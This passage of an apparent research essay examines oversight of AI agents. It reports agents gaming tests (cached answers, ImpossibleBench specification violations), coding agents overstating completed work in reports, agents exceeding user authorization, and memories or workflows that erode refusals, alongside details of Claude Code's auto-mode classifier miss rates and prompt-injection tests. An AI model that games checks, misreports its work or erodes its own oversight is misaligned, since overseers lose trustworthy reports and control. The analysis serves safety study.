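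But an organization can't simply freeze its evaluator. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) found that further training on a system's old outputs could make an evaluator worse, while training on current outputs brought larger gains. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) revised agents and their graders together. In mathematics, a grader tied to human grades of olympiad solutions outperformed fixed graders at a third of the search cost. In a writing task, the revised agents' work was accepted at 1.78 to 1.86 times the baseline rate, though by a panel of AI agents. The mathematics result is better evidence that the work improved, because the changing grader had stable human grades to match.

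The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends using a different judge for the final results than the one that guided the changes. Even if the two judges are not fully independent, the optimizer has not spent many rounds adapting to the second one.

How strict a judge should be depends on its purpose. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts optimized against strict judges tended to overfit to the training cases. Prompts optimized against lenient judges transferred better, so the paper recommends permissive judges for optimization. This is reasonable advice for writing a prompt that answers legal questions, but it doesn't justify using a lenient judge to decide which work passes. *AutoRefine* requires every new reason to fail a change in a judge's prompt to come with a reason to pass one, which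 keeps the judge from drifting towards rejecting everything. An organization worried about weaker oversight would also want every new reason to pass a change to come with a reason to fail one.

### Separating proposal, judgement and application

Wahi's main safeguard is that no component can both propose and apply a change, or both judge and act. One agent, the critic, diagnoses failed cases but may not write prompt text. The optimizer drafts a change but can't test or apply it. An AI auditor grades the draft but can't edit it. Only a coordinating agent has tools, and it may apply a change only after the draft passes a set of mechanical checks and the audit.

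Ordinary code checks each draft first. It rejects any draft that adds more than one example, makes more than two edits (five for a major restructuring), tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required format. The auditor can't overrule a rejection. It assesses what code can't, such as whether a new rule would hold beyond the cases that prompted it. Wahi points out that two rules can have identical wording while one comes from a published standard and the other from a coincidence in the test cases. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs to know where each rule came from, which most agent instruction files don't record.

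After applying a change, the coordinating agent reruns the training cases and reverses the change if the pass rate falls. It also runs a set of held-out cases, fixed at the start, which the agents proposing changes never see. It takes only an overall pass rate from these cases, so details of individual failures can't leak into the next draft.

The test sets are often too small for this. Wahi holds out no cases from sets with fewer than 20, and seven of the ten sets are that small. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers the similarity unlikely to be a coincidence, but a 10.5-point rise on 19 cases is a difference of two cases, and rerunning an unchanged set could shift the result by one case. A statistical test before adoption would have to account for that uncertainty.

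The last safeguard is a test case that no honest agent can pass. Wahi discovered its value by accident, when one contract case wrongly required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. Some agents used cached answers to get perfect scores, and passing this case revealed that they had cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) had earlier used the same principle in coding tasks, with tests that contradicted the written specification. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the tasks in one set, each time by violating the specification.

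A pass on such a case is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove cheating, since an ambiguous case or a software fault could also cause it. Wahi advises keeping these cases out of the main quality score. Otherwise the optimizer would try to match their deliberately wrong answers, much as it did with the mistaken tax label.

### What the safeguards caught

Over roughly 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals. Six changes lowered the pass rate, three contained instructions for the agent to read files or run commands, two added too many examples, one was the placeholder rubric, and one involved the unpassable case. All six changes that lowered the pass rate had satisfied the mechanical checks and won the AI auditor's approval, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The auditor reads the text of a change but can't see its effects, so only a rerun revealed the damage.

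Language models' leniency towards work like their own may add to the problem. The retry system may also add to it, because the optimizer gets up to three attempts and can use the auditor's earlier objections. A draft that passes on the third attempt may be better suited to this auditor without being better overall.

The figure of 13 includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi says elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. The two rejections for too many examples happened partly because the optimizer's own instructions allowed three examples per round while the check allowed one. More importantly, the figure leaves out the harmful changes that got through.

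The deletion of the tax rules could have been one of them. It could fit within the limit on edits and leave the format intact, and it raised the measured pass rate. The pass rate might have improved on held-out cases as well, since the same faulty conversion could have mislabelled them too. The auditor might have objected, but it had no better source of truth. Comparing the labels with the reviewers' comments would have been a more direct check, because the comments contradicted some of the labels.

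Wahi is the sole author of both papers and used only one model family. Most results come from single runs on small test sets, and the system runs on private infrastructure, so others can rebuild the design but not reproduce the numbers. The second paper reuses incidents from the first and adds no experiments with language models. The two papers show that such failures can happen in production and explain how, but they can't show how common the failures are.

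### An optimized judge for clinical notes

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a more controlled test of LLM judges that compare an AI-written medical note with the consultation transcript. The researchers took carefully checked notes and removed, added or altered one fact in each. The judges detected additions and alterations well but did little better than chance on missing facts.

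The team tried to fix this with GEPA. In the first attempt, the optimizer used 79 notes from 22 consultations and produced 21 candidate prompts. The winning prompt wrongly flagged 2 of 22 complete notes (9.1%). On consultations not used in the optimization, the judge with this prompt flagged complete notes in 49 of 224 judgements (21.9%) and notes with a missing fact in 135 of 586 (23.0%), so a flag gave almost no information about whether anything was missing.

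The small number of complete notes helps explain the gap. A prompt with a true false-alarm rate of 21.9% would flag two or fewer of 22 complete notes about one time in nine. With 21 candidates, the optimizer had a good chance of selecting a prompt that met the 10% limit on false alarms only by luck.

In a later attempt, Fox and colleagues used 45 consultations to generate changes, another 20 to select among them and 47 for a final test. One optimized prompt scored the flawed version of a note below the complete one 5.2 percentage points more often than the original prompt did on the selection cases, but 2.3 points less often on the final test. Without the final test, the team would have had no sign that the improvement was false.

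Other studies found mixed results. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a judge's prompt that was tuned with one model. That model's agreement with people was 0.555 on the tuning cases but 0.350 on held-out ones, while a different model using the prompt stayed at 0.71. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) reports that GEPA, without separate validation data, lowered the score on one task from 19.2 to 17.5, while another optimizer gained 20 points from the same data. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), optimization raised a judge's agreement with people from 0.80 to 0.86, but on only ten evaluation samples. Optimization can help, but the score used to guide it is poor evidence of whether the prompt improved.

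The first prompt in the clinical study was also better than its test suggested. It told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but during optimization the judge had no room to reason before answering, so it couldn't do this properly. When Fox and colleagues let it reason first and recalibrated its threshold for raising a flag, it caught 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones. They set the threshold after seeing results, so the exact figures need confirmation, but the original test conditions had still hidden a useful prompt. The fallback rating in Wahi's system caused the opposite error by making a useless prompt look good.

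The judges' difficulty with missing facts may extend to missing rules. An AI auditor that reads only the revised prompt has to notice that the tax rules are gone without any text to draw its attention to them. Checking each rule in the old version against the new version would make the deletion much easier to find.

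## Permission and alert rules derived from logs

System administrators derived rules from logs long before AI agents existed, and the rules depended on which events they read. Administrators who review refused requests tend to propose adding permissions, while those who review which permissions are in use tend to propose removing unused ones.

### Denied actions and used permissions

SELinux, a security layer for Linux, blocks any operation that its policy does not allow and normally logs the refusal. A companion program, audit2allow, reads the logged refusals and drafts rules that would allow the blocked operations. Red Hat's *Allowing Access* gives the example of certwatch, a program that watches for expiring security certificates. SELinux had stopped certwatch from writing to a directory named "cache", which carried the label var_t. From that one log entry, audit2allow drafted a rule that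 lets certwatch write to any directory labelled var_t, not just "cache".

Red Hat warns that rules derived from logs "may allow more access than required" and recommends posting them to a mailing list for review. Srivastava and Walsh (2010), in the manual page *audit2allow*, caution against "blindly implementing the sometimes broad changes" the tool recommends. Part of the difficulty is that a refusal can have several causes. Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials* tells administrators to check first for a mislabelled file and then for a changed configuration. The program may also have a bug, or the policy may be out of date. A request for major privileges could mean that an attacker has taken over the program. Administrators often can't identify the cause from the log entry alone, and audit2allow has little other information to use.

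Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a tool for narrowing the permissions of a user or program. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the tool reads up to 90 days of logged activity and drafts a policy containing the permissions used in that time. An administrator reviews the draft, adds whatever is missing and can then remove the broader policy. AWS warns that the logs have gaps. For instance, they don't track the permission to pass a role to another service, so the draft omits it even if the program needs it.

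Suppose an agent prepares invoices, and its log covers 90 days. Simplified, the two approaches would treat the log like this:

| Permission | Agent has it now | Log | Draft based on refusals | Draft based on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Yes | 4,000 uses | No change | Keep |
| Write invoices | Yes | 900 uses | No change | Keep |
| Delete invoices | Yes | No uses | No change | Remove |
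| Read salaries | No | 12 refusals | Allow | Leave out |

Either draft could be wrong. The agent might need salary data to bill for staff time, or it might delete duplicate invoices every January, outside the 90 days. AWS advises choosing the shortest possible period to get the draft sooner, but a shorter period is more likely to miss such rare tasks. AWS's tool also reads refused actions, so a reviewer should check that the draft doesn't allow access to the salary files.

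A wrongly removed permission is easier to notice than a wrongly granted one. If the administrator removes the permission to delete, the January task fails, the log records a refusal and somebody complains. But if the administrator allows access to salaries, the agent's reads succeed and look like any other authorized activity, so a review based on use would keep the permission. Running the second tool after the first therefore doesn't reliably undo the first one's mistakes.

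Srivastava and Walsh describe a third response to a refusal. If the blocked operation is harmless to the application, the administrator can keep blocking it and stop logging it. This reduces noise without granting access, but nobody reading the log will notice if the attempts become more frequent.

### Permission lists for coding agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has permission rules that allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval. According to Anthropic, the program around the model enforces these rules, so an instruction in the prompt can't change what the program allows. Claude Code can draft new rules from its own past sessions.

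Masaoka (2026), in *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, tested one such feature. The feature reads up to 50 recent sessions and proposes up to 20 actions that should no longer need approval. To qualify, an action must have appeared at least three times and must only read information. From 617 logged calls, the feature proposed four entries, all for looking up documentation. It excluded commands that could change files or run arbitrary programs, however often they appeared. Masaoka works for a company that resells Anthropic's products, but the test is easy to repeat.

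These proposals are fairly safe because they are limited to reading. Frequency only determines which of the harmless actions are worth listing. A feature that proposed whatever people had often approved would be much riskier, because people approve nearly everything.

Another feature drafts a description of the code hosts, storage and internal services that the user trusts, and sometimes drafts rules as well. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, the feature reads the project's files and the addresses and command names from recent sessions, but not the user's messages. The user must accept or discard the whole draft and can edit single entries only afterwards, so an unjustified entry could easily be accepted along with many good ones. Once the user accepts, Claude Code offers to remove older rules that automatically approve destructive commands. The same procedure can therefore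 loosen some rules and tighten others.

Users usually revise the rules because an action was refused. If Claude Code has blocked several actions and the user has not yet described any trusted services, it offers to draft the description. When the same destination is refused repeatedly, Anthropic advises adding it to the trusted list, since the refusals usually mean that the system lacks context. Anthropic also invites users to add prohibitions for dangers that the defaults miss, but these dangers produce no refusals, so users have to think of them without a prompt from the log.

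Some limits don't depend on the user's judgement in the moment. An organization can forbid actions outright in centrally managed settings. Anthropic's *Permission modes* also lists actions that Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks by default. Several concern the agent's own oversight, including merging a change that no person has approved, turning off automatic checks and disabling tests that protect security. These defaults guard against direct interference by the agent, but they help less when a person approves a poorly supported change to the rules.

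### A classifier in place of the person

The automatic reviewer in what Anthropic calls auto mode is a second model, the classifier, which reviews the riskier actions before they run, in place of a person. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this is meant to prevent the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. The analysis of item 7 had no such protection because it relied on the agents' own notes.

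Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended auto mode for isolated environments when it launched as a research preview. In August 2026 the company made it the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans, and it has since become the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic still warns that it doesn't guarantee safety. The change removed many human approvals, but Anthropic announced it and published tests, so it is very different from oversight drift.

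Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts; an earlier Anthropic account gave 93%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work, and in each session replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of them. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the tester refused a command that the classifier had allowed.

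The testers were working in an environment built for the study, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Engineers working on a real database may be more careful. Clearly dangerous commands are also an easy test for a classifier. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistakenly treated the user as having consented.

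Anthropic accepted more misses in auto mode to reduce false alarms. The classifier first runs a quick filter, then reasons more closely about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it also flagged 8.5% of harmless ones in a sample of 10,000. The second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The catch rate thus depends heavily on how ambiguous the cases are, so an organization would need to know how ambiguous its own agents' actions tend to be.

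OpenAI's Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try both products in 72 scenarios where the agent reads material containing malicious instructions, with ten attempts per scenario. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

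The perfect score is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears, because even without auto mode the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 attempts would typically produce one success or none. Codex's results, though worse, are stronger evidence that its check helps, because the attacks succeeded much more often without it.

### The silent check

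A check that never catches anything creates the same difficulty for whoever has to decide whether to keep it. Suppose an item on the invented company's checklist has made no true catch in 300 sessions, and an agent proposes to drop it. Let *p* be the chance that a session contains a problem the item would catch. If sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no such problem in 300 sessions is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest *p* still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

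(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

For *n* sessions without a catch, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In the example, 300 sessions without a catch are compatible with up to 100 catchable problems in the next 10,000 sessions. The true number may well be zero, but 300 sessions are too few to show that. To lower the limit to one problem in 10,000 sessions, the company would need about 30,000 sessions without a catch.

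The limit applies only to problems that the check would have caught. If the check detects half of all problems, the true rate could be as high as 2%. The calculation also assumes that future work resembles past work, and it covers only one check, although a company may loosen several controls at once.

Whether a possible rate of 1% justifies keeping the item depends on the cost of the check and the cost of the problem it catches. If the check costs 10 cents a session, at that rate it pays for itself when the average problem would cost more than $10. A check for exposed customer data would almost certainly meet that standard, but a check for inconsistent spelling might not.

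A checklist item may also catch nothing because it works. Coding agents that know the checklist can avoid the mistakes on it, so the review agent finds nothing to report. Someone who judged Aggarwal and Farhady Ghalaty's rules by the number of catches might call them useless once the mistakes had stopped, but deleting the rules might bring the mistakes back.

Once the company drops the item, its count of catches stays at zero even if the problem it checked for occurs. This can make the decision look right, much as earlier safe flights reassured NASA before the Challenger accident. Removing a permission that someone needs causes a visible refusal, but work continues smoothly after a needed check is removed. Removing whatever nobody has used therefore tightens control when applied to permissions and loosens it when applied to checks.

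### Sampling below the threshold

Banks face this problem when they look for money laundering. Their software raises an alert when a transaction crosses a threshold, investigators review the alert, and the bank reports suspicious activity to the authorities. Investigators don't normally see transactions just under the threshold, so they can't tell from the alerts alone when it is too high.

Banks use below-the-line testing to check whether an alert threshold is too high. Before moving the threshold, they sample cases just under it and have investigators examine them as if they had triggered alerts. If many are suspicious, the threshold should be lowered. Above-the-line testing examines cases just over the threshold to check whether those alerts are useful. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, reviewed their monitoring systems. Its *Insights for Design, Implementation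 and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) includes both tests among the methods the banks commonly used.

U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts to what its small staff could handle. From 2007 it also sampled transactions just below its alert thresholds. According to *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead ended the testing in April 2012.

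The bank's later re-examination of six months of activity produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2018), which also announced a $528 million penalty. That is about one report for every 11 alerts, far below the 50% in the samples. The re-examination also covered other gaps in monitoring, and cases further below a threshold are presumably less suspicious. A sample from just below a threshold can therefore guide a small change to it, but can't be used to estimate all the suspicious activity below it.

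The bank's case shows that an organization can stop a test because its results are inconvenient. It was not oversight drift, though, because bank officials deliberately hid the limits from their regulator. The regulator had also recommended an independent validation of the monitoring software, but the bank had the employee who managed the software validate it. An agent that assesses a change to its own checks is in a similar position to that employee.

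The invented company could use the method before narrowing item 7. A person would check 60 recent changes to payment code, all just under the proposed 50-line limit, for missing tests. Six real omissions would be a strong argument against the new limit. If the person found none, then by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 5%, and the manager could decide whether that was acceptable.

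The method works for any check that produces a score. Claude Code's classifier, for instance, rates actions on an internal severity scale in most sessions, so Anthropic could sample actions that fell just short of a block. A check that outputs only yes or no has no such near misses. After retiring one, the company could still run it on a random share of the work, without blocking anything, and have a person read what it flags.

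### When fewer alerts catch more

Removing alerts can also improve oversight, because people who see too many may stop reading them. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If fewer prompts kept reviewers as attentive as they were at the start, they would still refuse about 5% of all dangerous commands when only 29% reached them, because 17% of 29% is about 5%.

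That calculation assumes that pruning restores attention, which the experiment did not test. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so testers who had already gone through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with. Even for a fresh reviewer, 17% is a poor catch rate. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission prompts, which suggests that they can still be critical. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference isn't purely due to attention.

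A stronger argument for pruning is that many users remove prompts themselves when nobody does it for them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules allowing shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules were extremely broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. A shorter list of prompts or a classifier would give many of these users more scrutiny of their agents' actions than they have now.

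Better targeting can sometimes reduce both false alarms and missed risks. HKMA found that when banks grouped their customers badly, the thresholds produced more false alarms and could also leave higher risks unmonitored. In U.S. Bank's own samples, half of the cases just below its alert limits deserved a report. This contradicts an argument the bank might have made, that its roughly 30 investigators needed fewer alerts to do their work well. The limits would have been much easier to defend if nearly all of those cases had been innocent.

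One bank in HKMA's review uses a machine learning model to score every alert. People review the high-risk alerts, and the system closes the low-risk ones automatically, which reduces the investigators' workload. Staff then check a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracks the percentage that the system closed wrongly.

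## Agents that learn from their own records

The bank's staff can recheck an alert that the system closed by looking at the customer's transactions, which the system did not write. But an organization that revises its rules from agents' notes has only the agents' account of what happened. Some agents already adjust their behaviour based on such accounts, and experiments on them show how a record can mislead even when every entry is true.

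### Four ways an agent can change itself

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's changes to itself lead to unintended and harmful results. In their account, an agent works on a task, receives feedback and updates one of four things. It can retrain its underlying model on tasks it generated itself, add experiences to its memory, write or download tools for later use, or rearrange its workflow, which is the sequence of model calls that produces an answer. They found problems with all four kinds of update. Memory and workflow are the closest to process rules, because both steer a model without altering it.

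One memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it for harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its prompt. It refused 99.4% of the requests without them and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing, so nobody had taught the agent to comply. But the experiment only compared these strategies with none, so any long piece of coding advice might have had the same effect.

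The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for the arrangement of model calls that scores best. AFlow started with a single call to the model Qwen2.5-72B and optimized the workflow for 20 rounds on programming exercises. The best version generated three answers and combined them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%, although nothing about the workflow looked dangerous. Shao and colleagues traced part of the drop in refusals to the combining step, which tended to select detailed answers. Given one program that contacted an attacker's server and another that only printed a message saying it had, the combining step selected the first.

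Making three attempts could also weaken refusals by itself. If the model refused each attempt independently 36.3% of the time, it would refuse all three only 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the observed 5.6%. But the team ran the model with little randomness, so the attempts were probably not independent, and the preference for detail must have mattered too. Either way, the score that guided the search measured only how well the code worked, so it gave no credit for refusing.

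### What a memory of successes leaves out

Another of the team's experiments shows more clearly how agents can draw the wrong lesson from true records. The researchers wrote memories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each listing past actions and the feedback they had earned, then gave the agents a new query. In more than 60% of the 40 cases, leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the kind of action that had earned good feedback before, even though it now harmed the user or the company. One medical agent, for example, offered a gunshot victim reassurance and suggested breathing deeply. Without the memories, no model made such a harmful choice in any of the cases.

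Suppose a service agent refunds a customer whose parcel arrived broken, and the customer gives it five stars. The agent's memory keeps the refund and the rating. It may not keep the damage that justified the refund, and it doesn't include the cost to the company, because only customers give ratings. When the next customer is merely annoyed, the agent looks up a similar conversation, finds that a refund worked and offers another. This customer also gives five stars, so the memory now holds two examples in favour of refunds.

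Shao and colleagues watched this happen in a simulated run of 100 rounds. The agent behaved safely until round 60, when its performance on the test queries collapsed. According to its logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund some time in the previous ten rounds and received a high rating. The exact timing means little, because this was one run with ten test queries at each check, but the agent had turned a single highly rated mistake into a policy. The 40 cases are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers wrote those memories. The cases do show how an agent acts once it has a misleading memory.

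A review agent could learn a similar lesson at the invented company. Engineers often dismiss its objections within the hour, but when it lets a faulty change through, nobody complains that day, and the fault turns up weeks later in somebody else's records, if at all.

The team's repairs helped only partly. Telling SE-Agent to treat memories as references and decide independently raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 percentage points it had lost. In the cases with handwritten memories, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's combining step raised refusals from 5.6% to 13.1%, still far below the original 36.3%. Such reminders may make an agent more cautious, but they can't supply reasons that are missing from its memory.

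### Newer models and a social network for agents

In February 2026, a team that included some of the same researchers repeated the test with 11 newer models. The table gives results for six of those models, averaged over the four domains (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*).

| Model | Unsafe answers without memory | With memory | With memory and a reminder |
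|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 77.5% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4 | 12.5% | 75% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 15% | 65% | 65% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 12.5% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The effect is clearest in customer service. Every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers in at most 10% of the service cases without memory and in at least 90% with it. The sales cases show the effect less clearly, because most models already gave unsafe answers in at least 40% of them without memory. Each model was tested on only 40 cases, so small differences are weak evidence. The apparent harm from the reminder to Seed-OSS-36B, for example, is a difference of two cases.

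Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any condition, so a model can evidently read a misleading memory without copying it. But in a separate test, it adopted code from software projects that contained hidden malicious code in 86% of cases. A safety reminder reduced that rate to 3%.

Liu and colleagues also found a case in which agents rewrote their own instructions and became safer. Agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could edit the file that held their core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tried 30 attacks that hid malicious instructions in web pages. All four models resisted better with the edited file. For the most vulnerable model, successful attacks fell from 16 to 10.

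The likely explanation is that each group of agents acted on what it had read. The service agents had read about well-rated refunds, while the Moltbook agents had read warnings about attacks. Discussions of safety made up 34 of the 100 most popular posts on Moltbook, which Liu and colleagues attribute to human interference in the forum. The choice of records therefore matters even when an agent has no tendency of its own to loosen or tighten the rules.

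### How often agents' reports are false

The records in those experiments were accurate, but reports from real coding agents often aren't, according to Yang, He and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They drew 500 sessions at random from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents, and selected one report from each where they could, which gave them 435 work reports. They then compared the claims in each report with the agent's recorded actions and results up to that point. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established, but not merely because a test was missing.

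Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Most claims were still faithful. The accuracy figures Yang and colleagues give for a detector imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

The team examined 339 false claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted. In 69% of them, the agent overstated what its work had achieved, though it had often done real work too. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. A third added four tasks to a list of six but reported 14 pending tasks, and the wrong number went into the project's status file, where later agents could have read it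 as fact.

*AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the records. Nine reports contained claims that the records contradicted, and all nine said the task was complete. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash had been improving an existing agent, and its report left out four regressions it had recorded for the version it delivered.

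These numbers are small, but the direction of the errors matters for anyone revising rules. If agents understated their success as often as they overstated it, the errors would tend to cancel out over many notes. When nearly all the errors overstate success, collecting more notes makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. A company that reads 1,000 such notes will be confident that its agents need less checking than they do.

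It is unclear whether false reporting is becoming more common. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting featured in 22.58% of these episodes, not of all sessions. This share rose between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so agents may not have misreported more often. The rise wasn't statistically significant within either code editors or command-line tools alone. Part of it may reflect a shift to command-line agents, where inaccurate self-reporting makes up a larger share of episodes.

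The same study suggests that agents rarely correct the record unprompted. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9% of episodes. Of those episodes, the agent corrected itself in 3% and changed course after the developer objected in 91%. When an agent works overnight, nobody is there to object, so a false statement in its notes would probably remain when the monthly analysis begins.

### Going back to the logs

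A report can also mislead by omission. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with the action logs that the surrounding software records automatically. Across 5,851 sessions, the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of the rest was presumably routine, such as opening files, and didn't need reporting. But coverage was no lower in sessions that later needed human correction, so readers can't use a sparse report as a warning sign.

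The study also compared reports with the agents' announced plans. On the whole, reports did not resemble the plan more than they resembled the actual work, but they moved closer to the plan as the work departed from it. This is a problem for rule revision, which depends on learning where the work did not go as expected. If an agent planned to run all the tests but ran only some, a report that follows the plan could hide the reason to keep a rule about testing.

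Most of this evidence comes from one dataset, SWE-chat. Yang and colleagues relied on it, as did Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, and Tang and colleagues used it for part of their data, so their findings don't independently confirm one another. The developers whose sessions it contains agreed to publish them, and about 83% of the sessions come from Claude Code, so rates in private companies or with other agents could be quite different.

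One remedy is to have a model check reports against the logs. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that breaks a report into claims, looks for evidence on each and flags those that the log doesn't support. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found only 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. So a team can make detection much more accurate by improving the instructions, without using a better model.

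Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich got worse results from a smaller, older model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked it whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not settle. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 66 and a human coder accepted 36, so the researchers drew no conclusion about how many claims were false. An organization that used such a checker without a human sample would have believed its agents' reports were nearly twice as reliable as the human coder judged them to be.

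Models have more trouble finding relevant evidence in long logs. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could spot decisions that a user ought to verify. In one part of the test, they cut off 100 real sessions before the point where the user objected to something, then asked a model to identify the decision and cite the evidence. In one session, an agent's clean-up step risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. Given the original trace, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest sessions, but only 42% of the longest.

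Sun and colleagues then organized the logs before a model read them. Ordinary code, not a language model, splits each log into pieces and gives each piece an identifier and a link to its source. It groups the pieces into units that each contain a request, the agent's actions and its response, and arranges these by task in their original order. The reader can follow a task from request to result and trace any finding to the original entry. With this arrangement, all eight models tested cited correct evidence more often, and in the longest sessions the average for the three models rose by about 11 percentage points. Even the best models cited none of the right evidence in 39% of sessions.

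Raw logs are therefore better evidence than summaries only if the reader can find what matters in them. A company that asks a model to draw lessons from a month of logs may get another unreliable summary, but it can check that summary against the logs.

### When a model judges its own earlier work

Who reads the records also matters. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge an action more favourably when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, the model saw code in a new conversation, presented as a user's submission. In the other versions, the code appeared as the model's previous answer, or the model wrote and rated it within a single answer.

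In one test, GPT-5 rated its own fixes for software problems, some of which had passed the project's tests and some had failed. The researchers measured how often it rated a randomly chosen passing fix above a randomly chosen failing one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated the fix in a new conversation, 0.92 when the fix appeared as its previous answer, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one go. It therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly in a new conversation and about 11 in 100 when it wrote and rated the fix together. The scores fell mainly because GPT-5 gave failing fixes higher ratings, and those are the fixes a reviewer most needs to recognize.

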